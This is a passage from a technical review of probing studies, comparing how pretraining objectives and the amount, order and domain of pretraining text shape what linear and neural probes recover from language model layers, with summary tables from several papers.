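Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained small transformers on three objectives: translation, next-token prediction and masked prediction. All the models had six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, and they shared the same initial weights, English text and English vocabulary. The main set of models used 5.8 million sentence pairs from an English-German translation corpus. For translation, Voita et al. examined only the encoder, which passes its vectors to a separate decoder and so does not predict words itself.

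They first estimated how much information a token's vector carries about the token's identity. They collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors and replaced each vector with its cluster number. The mutual information between tokens and cluster numbers is higher when fewer different tokens share a cluster.

In the next-token model, this mutual information fell steadily from layer to layer, and in the translation encoder it fell much less. In the masked model, it fell at first and then rose in the top two layers, where the model has to restore the token. The recovered information must have come from the neighbouring tokens. Voita and colleagues also looked at tokens that the masking procedure had replaced with random ones. In higher layers, the vectors at those positions contained less information about the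 replacement and more about the original token.

A second measure scored how close one set of vectors is to a linear transformation of another. Models with different objectives were much further apart than models that differed only in their seed. The translation encoder and the masked model were closer to each other than either was to the next-token model. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because both have access to the whole sentence and have to represent the current word, whereas the next-token model has to represent the following one.

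To test grammar, they took many occurrences of 100 words, found the vectors most similar to each occurrence's vector at each layer, and counted how often these had the same supertag as the occurrence. A supertag specifies which phrases a word combines with on its left and right. "Book" in the example needs a subject on its left and an object on its right. In the masked model, agreement on supertags declined in the upper layers. In the next-token model, agreement on the left part of the supertag rose and then declined, while agreement on the right part increased.

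This is good evidence that the objective affects which information dominates a vector at each depth, but Voita and colleagues didn't train a probe. A linear probe can detect a property encoded in a few directions of a vector even when most of the vector encodes something else. A property could therefore decline by their measure while probe accuracy stays nearly the same.

### Language modelling against three other objectives

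Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, trained probes to compare four pretraining objectives in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The objectives were language modelling, English-to-German translation, reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding) and generating the sentence that follows it (skip-thought). The pretraining text came from one collection of translation and news data, in samples of 1, 5, 15 and 63 million sentences. Translation was limited to the two smallest samples because it needs sentence pairs.

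The bidirectional language model consisted of two separately trained halves, one predicting the next word and the other the previous word. Each half had vectors of 500 numbers, so the combined vector had 1,000, the same as the vectors of the other networks, including a forward-only language model. The probe was a small neural network with 1,000 hidden units that predicted either one of 45 part-of-speech tags or one of 1,327 supertags.

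The table gives accuracy at each network's best layer. "Most data" means 63 million sentences, or 5 million for translation.

| Objective | Part of speech, 1 million sentences | Part of speech, most data | Supertags, 1 million sentences | Supertags, most data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, both directions | 96.4 | 96.9 | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Translation | 95.7 | 96.0 | 91.4 | 92.2 |
| Skip-thought | 90.8 | 95.6 | 84.4 | 90.3 |
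| Language modelling, forward only | 94.5 | 95.4 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Autoencoding | 92.4 | 91.8 | 84.0 | 83.2 |
| None (random weights) | 93.8 | 93.8 | 85.4 | 85.4 |

The bidirectional language model trained on 1 million sentences beat the models trained on every other objective, whatever amount of data they used. But it led the translation model trained on 5 million sentences by only 0.4 points on part of speech and 0.3 on supertags, and Zhang and Bowman don't report how much the scores of trained networks vary between seeds.

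The effect of the objective also depended on the amount of data. Skip-thought trailed the bidirectional language model on part of speech by 5.6 points with 1 million sentences but by 1.3 points with 63 million. It was the only objective still clearly improving at the larger size. Autoencoding didn't improve consistently with more data, probably because a network can reproduce its input by copying it.

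The forward-only model predicts words just as the bidirectional model does, but it scored 8.2 points lower on supertags and 1.5 points lower on part of speech. On supertags it did slightly worse than an untrained network with access to context on both sides. So a large gap between a masked model and a next-token model may reflect the context each can attend to and have little to do with the prediction task.

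Zhang and Bowman mention that language models may also succeed because they make a prediction at every word, as the probe does, while the encoders trained on the other objectives don't.

### Why untrained networks did so well

The untrained network scored within about 3 points of the best language model on part of speech and 8 points on supertags. Zhang and Bowman then trained the probes on only 10% or 1% of the labelled sentences. In the table below, the language model is the bidirectional one trained on 63 million sentences, and the last column shows the results of always choosing a word's most common tag.

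| Task and share of probe data | Language model | Untrained network | Most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 96.9 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 94.8 | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags, 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Supertags, 1% | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

With 1% of the data, the untrained network did worse than the most-common-tag baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with plenty of labelled data, the probe identifies the neighbouring words from a word's vector and memorizes which tag goes with which combination of words. This can work even with random layers, since they also mix information about neighbouring words into each vector.

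They tested this directly by training a probe to identify a nearby word from a vector. For example, given the vector for "NLP" in "I love NLP", the probe might have to identify "I", the word two places back. They limited the possible answers to about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The probe did better with vectors from the untrained networks than with vectors from any trained one. The trained networks' better tagging scores must therefore come from something other than how easily a probe can identify neighbouring words. Voita and colleagues explain this result the same way they explain their own results, by saying that training removes details of the input that don't help with the objective, while nothing causes an untrained network to lose them.

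The amount of probe data also affects comparisons between trained networks. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe data to 1%, the gap between the language model and skip-thought, each trained on 63 million sentences, grew from 1.3 to 4.6 points on part of speech and from 2.8 to 5.5 on supertags. If a study finds only small differences between objectives, part of the reason may be that it gave its probes a lot of labelled data.

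Part of speech was easier to predict from the first layer than from the second in nearly all the networks, including the untrained one. That pattern comes from the network design, so finding it in a trained model isn't evidence about the effect of its pretraining objective.

### Five objectives, two of them nearly impossible

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, expected that objectives with a clear connection to language would teach a model more grammar than arbitrary ones. They pretrained BERT models on the same books and English Wikipedia, 2.7 billion tokens in all, with five objectives:

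- **Masked words:** restore the hidden tokens, as in BERT.
- **Shuffled-word detection:** find tokens that have been swapped within the passage or replaced with random ones.
- **First characters:** predict only the first character of a hidden token, such as "b" for "book".
- **Character-code sums:** add up the numeric codes of the hidden token's characters and predict the remainder after division by 5. For "book", that is 98 + 111 + 111 + 107 = 427, which leaves 2.
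- **Random labels:** predict a number from 0 to 4 that has been assigned to the hidden token at random.

For each objective, they trained models with 12, 8 and 4 layers. They then trained a small neural network as a probe at every layer, on nine of the ten tasks published by Conneau and colleagues. The table gives accuracy at the best layer of the 12-layer (base) models. The averages are simple means of the nine scores.

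| Task | Masked words | Shuffled-word detection | First characters | Character-code sums | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 95.0 |
| Depth of syntactic tree | 41.5 | 45.2 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 39.6 |
| Top constituents | 76.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 71.4 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 86.5 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| Tense | 88.5 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
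| Subject number | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 74.3 |
| Object number | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 70.3 |
| One noun or verb replaced | 61.7 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| Two clauses in reversed order | 65.5 | 69.2 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 63.3 |
| Average | 76.4 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 67.3 |

(Top constituents are the main phrases that a sentence divides into. The paper's text credits the 83.6 on that task to masked words, but its tables give masked words 76.9.)

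Predicting character-code sums is close to impossible for a person, but a model trained to do it scored about as well on average as the one trained to predict masked words, and 4.5 points better on the top constituents task. Alajrami and Aletras conclude that the pretraining text and model size may matter more than the objective, and that models may mainly learn which words occur together.

The objective mattered more after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The base models pretrained on masked words and on shuffled-word detection each averaged 79.8, compared with 76.7 for first characters and 75.2 for character-code sums. Models with similar probing scores can therefore differ in how useful they are for other tasks.

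The results for random labels are the strangest because the smaller model did better. On subject number, the 8-layer model scored 84.3, not far below the scores for the other objectives, while the base model scored 74.3. The learning rate may explain the difference. Alajrami and Aletras used 0.0001 for the 8-layer model and 0.000005, a twentieth of that, for the base model, so the base model may have changed too little from its initial weights.

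The other base models also differed in learning rate, which was 0.0001 for masked words and half that for the remaining three objectives. These differences are smaller, but they make it harder to attribute a gap of a point or two to the objective.

The 8-layer models pretrained on random labels averaged 72.2 over the nine tasks, while those pretrained with other objectives averaged 73.5 to 75.8. For the 4-layer models, the averages were 71.9 with random labels and 72.1 to 74.6 with the other objectives. It is unclear why a model should learn anything from random labels. Even pointless training may change how the layers mix information from different tokens, in a way that helps a probe trained on 100,000 sentences. Probing an untrained version of each model, using much less data, would help test this explanation.

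### The vector at the start of the input

All these probes used the vector of a marker token that BERT puts at the start of every input. Google trained the released BERT to judge from this vector whether two passages belong together, so the vector had to summarize the input. Alajrami and Aletras left that task out. When a model is trained only to predict hidden tokens, the marker's final vector doesn't affect any prediction, so training doesn't shape it directly. In earlier layers, the marker's vector affects the predictions only if other tokens attend to it.

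Leaving out next-sentence prediction may lower some probing scores. Alajrami and Aletras quote results that Jawahar and colleagues published in 2019 for a BERT base model trained on both that task and masked-word prediction. It scored 84.1 on top constituents and 78.7 on reversed clauses, while the model trained only on masked words scored 76.9 and 65.5. On subject number, the two models were less than a point apart. The older model was also trained for much longer, so the missing task may explain only part of the difference.

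The marker also makes the layer profiles harder to interpret. On detecting swapped words, the probe scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing, up to layer 3 for the model pretrained on shuffled-word detection and up to layer 6 for the one pretrained on first characters. The words' own vectors presumably contain information about word order well before that, so the profile probably shows when the marker's vector picks it up, which could be several layers after it becomes readable elsewhere.

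Probes for subject number did best at layer 5 in the model pretrained to detect shuffled words and at layer 10 in the model pretrained to predict masked words. The models may represent number at different layers, or the information may just reach the marker's vector at different layers. Alajrami and Aletras released their models, so someone could test this by repeating the probes on averaged word vectors.

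### Function words

Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, studied function words such as "but", "the", "not" and "below", which contribute to meaning mainly by connecting or modifying other words. They built nine small test sets, with 3,544 examples in total, by changing function words in existing sentences and asking people to label the results.

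In four of the tasks, the probe predicts whether a sentence is acceptable. For example, "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh" is odd because the two halves don't contrast. The other five are natural language inference tasks, in which the probe predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

Kim and colleagues trained the same two-layer recurrent network on seven objectives. The table gives average accuracy for the two groups of tasks, computed from rounded scores.

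| Pretraining | Training examples | Acceptability | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 30.3 million | 68 | 53 |
| Supertags | 38,000 | 68 | 49 |
| Natural language inference | 393,000 | 62 | 58 |
| Translation | 3.4 million | 61 | 55 |
| Matching images and captions | 592,000 | 60 | 49 |
| Choosing a connecting word between clauses | 151,000 | 59 | 55 |
| Skip-thought | 4 million | 58 | 46 |
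| None (random weights) | – | 54 | 53 |

Over all nine tasks, language modelling scored highest, at 62%, followed by supertags and natural language inference at 60% each. Kim and colleagues regard the three as comparable because the scores of untrained networks varied by about a point between seeds.

The averages obscure large differences between tasks. Language modelling improved acceptability judgments by about 15 points over an untrained network but did not improve results on the five inference tasks. Pretraining on natural language inference unsurprisingly helped most on those tasks, because Kim and colleagues trained the probe for them on the same inference dataset they had used for pretraining. That probe was also large, with its own attention mechanism and recurrent network, so it could learn much of the task by itself.

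Pretraining sometimes lowered the scores. On spatial expressions, the untrained network scored 54% and the one trained on image captions scored 40%. Kim and colleagues think that captions favor the concrete meanings of prepositions. Of the sentence pairs with "below", the caption model got 7 of the 11 right in which the word referred to a place, but none of the 6 in which it had an abstract meaning, such as an income below a certain level. The inference model got 7 of the concrete pairs and 3 of the abstract ones right. With so few pairs, this illustrates the explanation more than it tests it.

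Kim and colleagues held the network constant but not the text. Language modelling had 800 times as many training examples as supertags, and each objective used its own kind of text. It is impressive that supertags did so well with so little data, but the comparison can't show how the two objectives would rank on the same corpus. (They also report scores for BERT, but they fine-tuned it, so those aren't probing results.)

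### Masked and next-token models trained on the same data

The most relevant comparison for probing current models is between masked and next-token prediction. Since 2025, researchers have released matched models for this comparison at a much larger scale.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) present Ettin, a set of paired models with 17 million to 1 billion weights, in *Seq vs Seq*. The two models in each pair have the same layers, training recipe and data, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in the objective (masked or next-token prediction) and the attention pattern that goes with it. After fine-tuning on MNLI, an inference dataset, the masked model with 150 million weights scored 89.2 and the next-token model with 400 million scored 88.2. Next-token models were better on average at tasks that involve generating text.

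They also trained finished models for another 50 billion tokens on the opposite objective. Training next-token models on masked tokens did little to improve their MNLI scores. It improved document retrieval more, but the converted model with 400 million weights still scored 41.4, below the 42.2 of the model trained on masked tokens from the start.

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion weights, most of them on 100 billion tokens of the same English text. They fine-tuned each model on 12 datasets with six learning rates and five seeds. Models trained with masked prediction were generally better than next-token models at classifying whole texts and answering questions. Next-token models did equally well at labelling individual tokens, for instance as parts of names,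 and were clearly better at this with 610 million weights.

Next-token models did better than masked models on text classification and question answering until about step 10,000 of 42,000, when masked models overtook them. One reason for the early lead may be that next-token models make more predictions on the same text. Comparing the two early in training can therefore favor next-token prediction even if masked prediction would do better by the end.

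The two studies disagree about models converted from next-token prediction to masked prediction. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got better results by training a next-token model further on masked prediction than by training a masked model for longer. Weller and colleagues suspect that this advantage is limited to short training, since they trained their own models on about 20 times as much data.

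Both studies measured performance mainly after fine-tuning, so their results don't show what a probe would find in the frozen vectors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also let the next-token models attend in both directions during fine-tuning, so their token-labelling scores reflect how well a model adapts. A probe on the same model's original vectors would probably score lower, because each vector is computed without the words to its right.

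Both suites also change the attention pattern whenever they change the objective, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. The same problem affects masked diffusion models, which are newer models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares them with next-token models in a controlled setup but notes that attention in both directions makes a direct comparison harder. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) addresses a different problem, the effect of the initial weights. To distinguish the effects of the diffusion objective from properties inherited from next-token training, it includes a diffusion model trained from scratch.

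The Ettin models are public, with more than 200 saved stages of training, so probing them to fill this gap would take fairly little work. A researcher could reduce the effect of attention by choosing properties that depend only on the words to the left, such as the left part of a supertag, which Voita and colleagues used. If the masked model still did better on such properties, access to the right-hand context would be a less likely explanation.

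### Layer profiles and best-layer scores

Voita and colleagues found that the pretraining objective had large effects, while Alajrami and Aletras found small ones. This may be because Voita and colleagues compared the models layer by layer, whereas Alajrami and Aletras based their conclusion on each model's best layer. Two models can reach the same best score at different depths, and comparing only their best scores would miss that difference.

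Alajrami and Aletras also published scores for every layer, which makes it possible to test this. For eight of their tasks, the table gives the gap in points between the highest and lowest scores among the four base models trained on something other than random labels.

| Task | Gap at layer 6 | Gap at layer 12 | Gap at each model's best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 1.5 | 16.2 | 3.1 |
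| Depth of syntactic tree | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Top constituents | 11.4 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 33.3 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Tense | 3.5 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Subject number | 6.0 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Object number | 3.4 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| One noun or verb replaced | 7.6 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Average | 8.9 | 7.8 | 4.6 |

How the results are summarized across layers explains part of the disagreement. The average gap is 4.6 points at each model's best layer and 7.8 at the last layer. Subject number shows the effect most clearly, with a gap of about 6 points at both layer 6 and the last layer but only 1.7 at each model's best layer. The layer 6 average is less informative because swapped words account for nearly half of it.

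The gaps at the last layer partly fit the explanation from Voita and colleagues. Between its best layer and layer 12, the masked-word model fell from 87.4 to 82.3 on subject number and from 96.0 to 73.9 on sentence length. The model trained on character-code sums, which has to distinguish only five classes, fell from 89.1 to 88.2 and from 92.9 to 86.4. But these scores come from the marker's vectors, which don't have to restore any token, so the match could be a coincidence.

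Some evidence from speech also suggests that the objective affects layer profiles. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) studied six models trained on spoken Dutch. They report that the level at which an objective is defined strongly affects how linguistic information is distributed across the layers and when it develops during training.

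The choice of summary can't explain everything, though. On three of the eight tasks, the objectives still differ by 6.7 to 8.6 points at their best layers. Zhang and Bowman also used the best layer, and with 63 million sentences they found a 9.9-point gap on supertags between the bidirectional language model and autoencoding. The objective therefore matters for at least some properties, even though the averages are similar.

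When scores differ widely between objectives, the objective most like the probing task often does best. Shuffled-word detection did best on detecting swapped words, and masked prediction did best on noticing a replaced noun or verb, which requires knowing which word fits. Pretraining on natural language inference helped most with the inference tasks of Kim and colleagues, and in the controlled comparison by Liu and colleagues, pretraining on a task related to the probing task usually worked better too. For number and tense, which none of Alajrami and Aletras's five objectives targets directly, the four objectives with meaningful labels scored within 3 points of one another.

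A researcher who wants to rank pretraining objectives in general therefore needs probing tasks that don't closely match any of them, because otherwise the choice of tasks can determine which objective ranks highest.

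## Testing the effect of the pretraining data

BERT and RoBERTa both learned to fill in masked words, but RoBERTa trained on about 30 billion words, nine times as many as BERT, and its data included news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia. If a probe scores higher on RoBERTa, the amount and the kind of text are both possible reasons.

Pretraining on more text gives a model more examples of "book" as a verb, which should help a probe recognize the verb in "Guests book rooms in Sandhamn". Text from hotel websites should also help, because it uses "book" as a verb more often than novels do. If the words in every training sentence are shuffled, the model can't learn that the word right after "Guests" is often a verb. Fine-tuning can also remove information, since a model fine-tuned to tell good reviews from bad ones isn't trained to distinguish nouns from verbs.

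### From one million to 30 billion words

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) is the main study of how the amount of pretraining text affects probing results. It uses the MiniBERTas, twelve RoBERTa models from earlier work, three trained on each of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. It also includes the released RoBERTa base, trained on about 30 billion words, and three untrained copies of it.

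Zhang and colleagues used edge probing, in which a small neural network takes the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts whether a label applies, such as whether "rooms" is the object of "book". The probe uses a learned mix of all layers, and the ten tasks include part of speech, grammatical relations, named entities and coreference. They also measured codelength on the same tasks. Without a probe, they tested whether the models gave the grammatical sentence in each BLiMP pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on five language-understanding tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark.

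To compare tasks with different scales, they normalized each score $s$:

$$s_{\text{norm}} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

At first, $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ were the worst and best scores of any model, usually those of an untrained model and of the 30-billion-word model. In the revised version (2021), they come from a curve fitted to the scores,

$$E(P_n) = P_\infty - (P_\infty - P_0)\,e^{-\alpha n^{\beta}}$$

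where $n$ is the number of words, $P_0$ is the starting score and $P_\infty$ is the level at which the curve flattens out.

By this measure, models achieved 90% of the attainable improvement in edge probing with fewer than 20 million words. Syntactic tasks needed about 10 million, while semantic ones still improved slightly after 100 million. Codelength followed a similar curve. The exception was the Winograd task, which requires common sense to identify what a pronoun refers to and on which scores rose only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. The Winograd dataset is small and its results are noisy, and the codelength probes apparently failed to learn the task.

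Other abilities also needed far more text. On most of the SuperGLUE tasks, models improved fastest beyond 1 billion words and were still improving at 30 billion. The revised version adds a test of factual knowledge, on which models mostly improved fastest after 100 million words.

### Why a flat probing curve can mislead

Normalized scores don't show how many points are left to gain. If one task improves from 40 to 90 points and another from 90 to 95, the last 10% of the improvement is five points on the first task and half a point on the second. A normalized score of 1 is the best score that these models reached or that the curve predicts, not a perfect score.

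The BLiMP results are easier to interpret because Zhang and colleagues published them without normalization. The table shows the average accuracy for each amount of pretraining text, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Phenomenon | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 30 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 58.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 |
| Determiner and noun ("that chair") | 60.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
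| Subject and verb | 53.2 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 61.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 86.9 |
| Island effects | 49.3 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers | 65.8 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 86.6 |

Filler-gap dependencies link a word like "what" to a later gap in the sentence, and island effects are restrictions on where that gap can be. For example, "Which bikes is John fixing?" is grammatical, but "Which is John fixing bikes?" isn't.

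Agreement between determiners and nouns hardly improves after 10 million words. On islands, however, the models gain 13 points up to 100 million words and another 19 after that. These scores don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that 90% of the improvement on filler-gap dependencies and islands happens between 1 million and 100 million words. On all phenomena together, the error rate still falls by about a third between 100 million and 30 billion words, from 21.6% to 14.6%. "Saturated" is therefore a better description of the average of some fairly easy tasks than of knowledge of grammar.

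A model can also keep getting better at using information that a probe could already find. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on the MiniBERTas in which models could represent many linguistic features after little pretraining, but needed billions of words before they relied on those features over superficial ones when generalizing. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 32 open-weight models and found that syntactic features extracted by probes did not predict how well the models did on targeted tests of English syntax. So two models with the same probing score may still perform differently on tests of grammar.

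### What else differed between the models

The study doesn't completely isolate the effect of the amount of text. The MiniBERTas' text is three parts Wikipedia to one part Smashwords, a site for self-published books, while the model trained on 30 billion words also had news and web text. The late rise on the Winograd task could come from the news and web text. There is also only one model trained on that much text.

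The 1-million-word models are smaller than the others, with 6 layers and 45 million weights instead of 12 layers and 125 million. Their developers made them smaller to prevent overfitting, so some of the improvement from 1 million to 10 million words may be due to model size. The models within each group also differ in their training settings as well as their seeds. The developers trained 25 models with varying settings for each smaller amount of data and 10 for 1 billion words, then released the three from each group that predicted new text best.

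Training on more text is also different from training for longer. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Raffel and colleagues in which every model processed about 34 billion tokens, so the models with smaller corpora were trained on the same text many times. After fine-tuning, models whose corpus had about 500 million tokens did about as well as those whose corpus had 34 billion. The MiniBERTas' developers instead stopped training when predictions on held-out text stopped improving. A probing study that repeated a small corpus for a fixed number of steps might therefore find a different curve.

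In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) ran a structural probe on the same twelve models. This probe rebuilds syntactic trees from the distances between word vectors. The table shows the percentage of the tree's connections that the probe recovered and how often it found the root, which is usually the main verb.

| Words of pretraining text | Connections, average | Connections, lowest to highest | Root |
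|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56.2 | 55.8 to 57.0 | 57.0 |
| 10 million | 61.2 | 60.1 to 62.0 | 69.4 |
| 100 million | 69.3 | 68.5 to 70.0 | 80.8 |
| 1 billion | 73.6 | 70.8 to 77.2 | 84.2 |

Here the scores were still clearly rising at 1 billion words. But the three models trained on that much text differ by up to 6.5 points, even though the two furthest apart predict text almost equally well. A researcher with only one model for each amount of text could have found that going from 100 million to 1 billion words adds less than one point or almost nine, depending on which models they had.

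Pérez-Mayos and colleagues say they probed layer 7 of all the models because earlier work had found the most syntax there. The smallest models have only six layers, so it is unclear which layer those models' scores come from. Using a fixed layer may also put some models at a disadvantage if the best layer changes with the amount of pretraining text.

More text didn't always help in their tests without a probe. On SyntaxGym, a set of syntactic tests, one of the 100-million-word models beat all three 1-billion-word models and scored 15 points higher than another 100-million-word model.

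### Probing during training

Probing a model at several points in its training shows how quickly it learns a property. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa base on 205 gigabytes of text and saved about 62 checkpoints. They trained linear probes on a mix of all layers, using the tasks from the 2019 comparison of six released models. They also tested the model's factual knowledge, common sense and reasoning without a probe.

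The model made 97% of its improvement on the linguistic probing tasks within the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, it took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score, and it never learned some reasoning tasks, such as comparing the sizes of objects.

The first 20% of training is less than one pass through the text but still contains about 25 billion tokens, so this result doesn't show that a small corpus is enough. An early checkpoint also differs from a model fully trained on a small corpus because its learning rate schedule is unfinished and it has trained on little repeated text.

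Liu, Wang and colleagues then trained models on text from different domains and in different amounts. The models generally learned the various kinds of knowledge in the same order, but their learning speed and final scores changed. Linguistic knowledge was robust across domains, while knowledge of facts and common sense depended more on the domain. The researchers conclude that including more varied domains matters more than the quantity of data alone.

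### Training on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, changed the word order in the pretraining text and kept almost everything else the same. All their models use the RoBERTa base architecture. They trained each one for 100,000 steps with the same settings on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, using three seeds for each version of the text.

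In one version, they shuffled the words of every sentence so that no word stayed in its place. In others, they kept groups of two, three or four neighbouring words together and shuffled the groups. For a baseline, they replaced the text with words drawn at random according to their frequency in the corpus, so that even the words within a sentence were unrelated. They trained and tested the probes on normal sentences.

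The table gives the average percentage correct. The first row uses a network probe that finds the word on which another word depends, and the next five use tasks from Conneau and colleagues. The last row uses no probe; instead, the model chooses between the singular and plural form of a masked verb when another noun comes between the verb and its subject.

| Test | Normal order | Groups of four shuffled | Single words shuffled | Random words |
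|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 87.0 | 85.6 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 81.8 | 76.1 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Top constituents | 78.3 | 72.5 | 70.9 | 61.5 |
| Subject number | 85.1 | 85.7 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| Object number | 75.9 | 83.0 | 83.4 | 66.6 |
| Sentence length | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Choosing the verb form, no probe | 91.2 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

Shuffling single words in the pretraining text lowered the probing score for subject number by less than two points, but the same models were not much better than chance at choosing the right verb form. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests without a trained probe reveal failures of syntax that probes miss. Graichen and colleagues checked 147 probing studies of syntax and found that 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Since probes do this fairly well even with models trained on shuffled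 text, a probe's success alone is little evidence of what a model learned from normal text.

The normal model probably scored low on sentence length and object number simply because Sinha and colleagues probed only the last layer on these tasks. The masked model of Alajrami and Aletras had also lost much of its accuracy on sentence length by the last layer. The normal model might well have matched the shuffled ones at an earlier layer.

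### How much order the shuffled text kept

The shuffled text kept some of its word order. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them. If the tokenizer splits "Sandhamn" into "Sand", "ham" and "n", those tokens stay together in the right order wherever the word ends up. The model can learn from such sequences that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also keep some original word pairs by chance.

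To test this, they trained small models on 100,000 sentences, shuffling each sentence either before or after splitting its words into tokens. Shuffling after the split removed much of the regular pattern in the vectors that represent positions. Some of the pattern remained because certain words are more common in short sentences than in long ones, which still gives a hint about position. The pattern disappeared when they also drew the words at random from the whole corpus.

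They also trained a linear probe to predict which of two words comes first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time on the normal model, 72% on the model trained with single words shuffled and 50% on a model without position information. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model processing a normal sentence receives each word's position as part of its input, and the probe may only show that the model preserves this input.

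Splitting grammatical dependencies by the distance between the two words was more informative. The shuffled model came closest to the normal one for neighbouring words and did worse on longer dependencies. An average over all dependencies hides this because many of them are short.

Outside probing, the effect of shuffling also depends on the task. On two of the language-understanding tasks that Ravishankar and colleagues used for fine-tuning, shuffling single words lowered scores by 1.75 points on average, but on a group of more context-sensitive tasks it lowered them by 8.1. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) retested the models of Sinha and colleagues on word analogies and found only slight differences, some favoring shuffled text.

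### Different domains and child-directed speech

The content of a corpus is harder to change in a controlled way. *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) notes that researchers commonly define a domain by its source, such as a website, although texts from one source can differ in topic, genre, style and formality. Replacing Wikipedia with news therefore changes many things at once.

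In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) trained BERT models from scratch on each of seven collections, including movie reviews, tweets, news and medical abstracts. They also took a BERT model already trained on books and Wikipedia and trained it further on each collection. They kept the network design and the masked prediction objective the same and repeated each experiment with five seeds. The amount of text varied from 56,000 to 100 million words across the collections, compared with 3.3 billion for the books and Wikipedia text.

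The probes used the average word vector from the last layer for nine tasks, such as recognizing sentiment, topic or toxic comments. They had only 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, and the score combines the results for all these amounts. When the pretraining text came from the same collection as the task, the small specialized models were usually about as good as the general one, except with the 56,000-word collection, which was probably too small. When the text and task came from different collections, specialized pretraining sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

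To explain the difference, they measured how similar each collection was to the text of each task. One measure, n-gram coverage, is the share of the task's distinct words and short word sequences that also occur in the pretraining text:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|N_t \cap N_c|}{|N_t|}$$

Here $N_t$ is the set of sequences in the task's text and $N_c$ is the set in the pretraining corpus. For models trained further on a collection, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the gain in probing score. The correlation is strong, but these tasks depend heavily on vocabulary, and it may be weaker for part of speech or syntactic trees.

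A 2021 study suggested that text addressed to children is especially good for learning English grammar. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on such text with models trained on Wikipedia in English, French and German, using both masked and next-token prediction. On three sets of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, the Wikipedia models did better in most cases. Padovani and colleagues stress that such tests have to control for word frequency, since a model may do better simply because the test contains words that were common in its training text. Their tests used no probe, so probing the models' frozen vectors might give a different ranking.

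### The missing layer profiles

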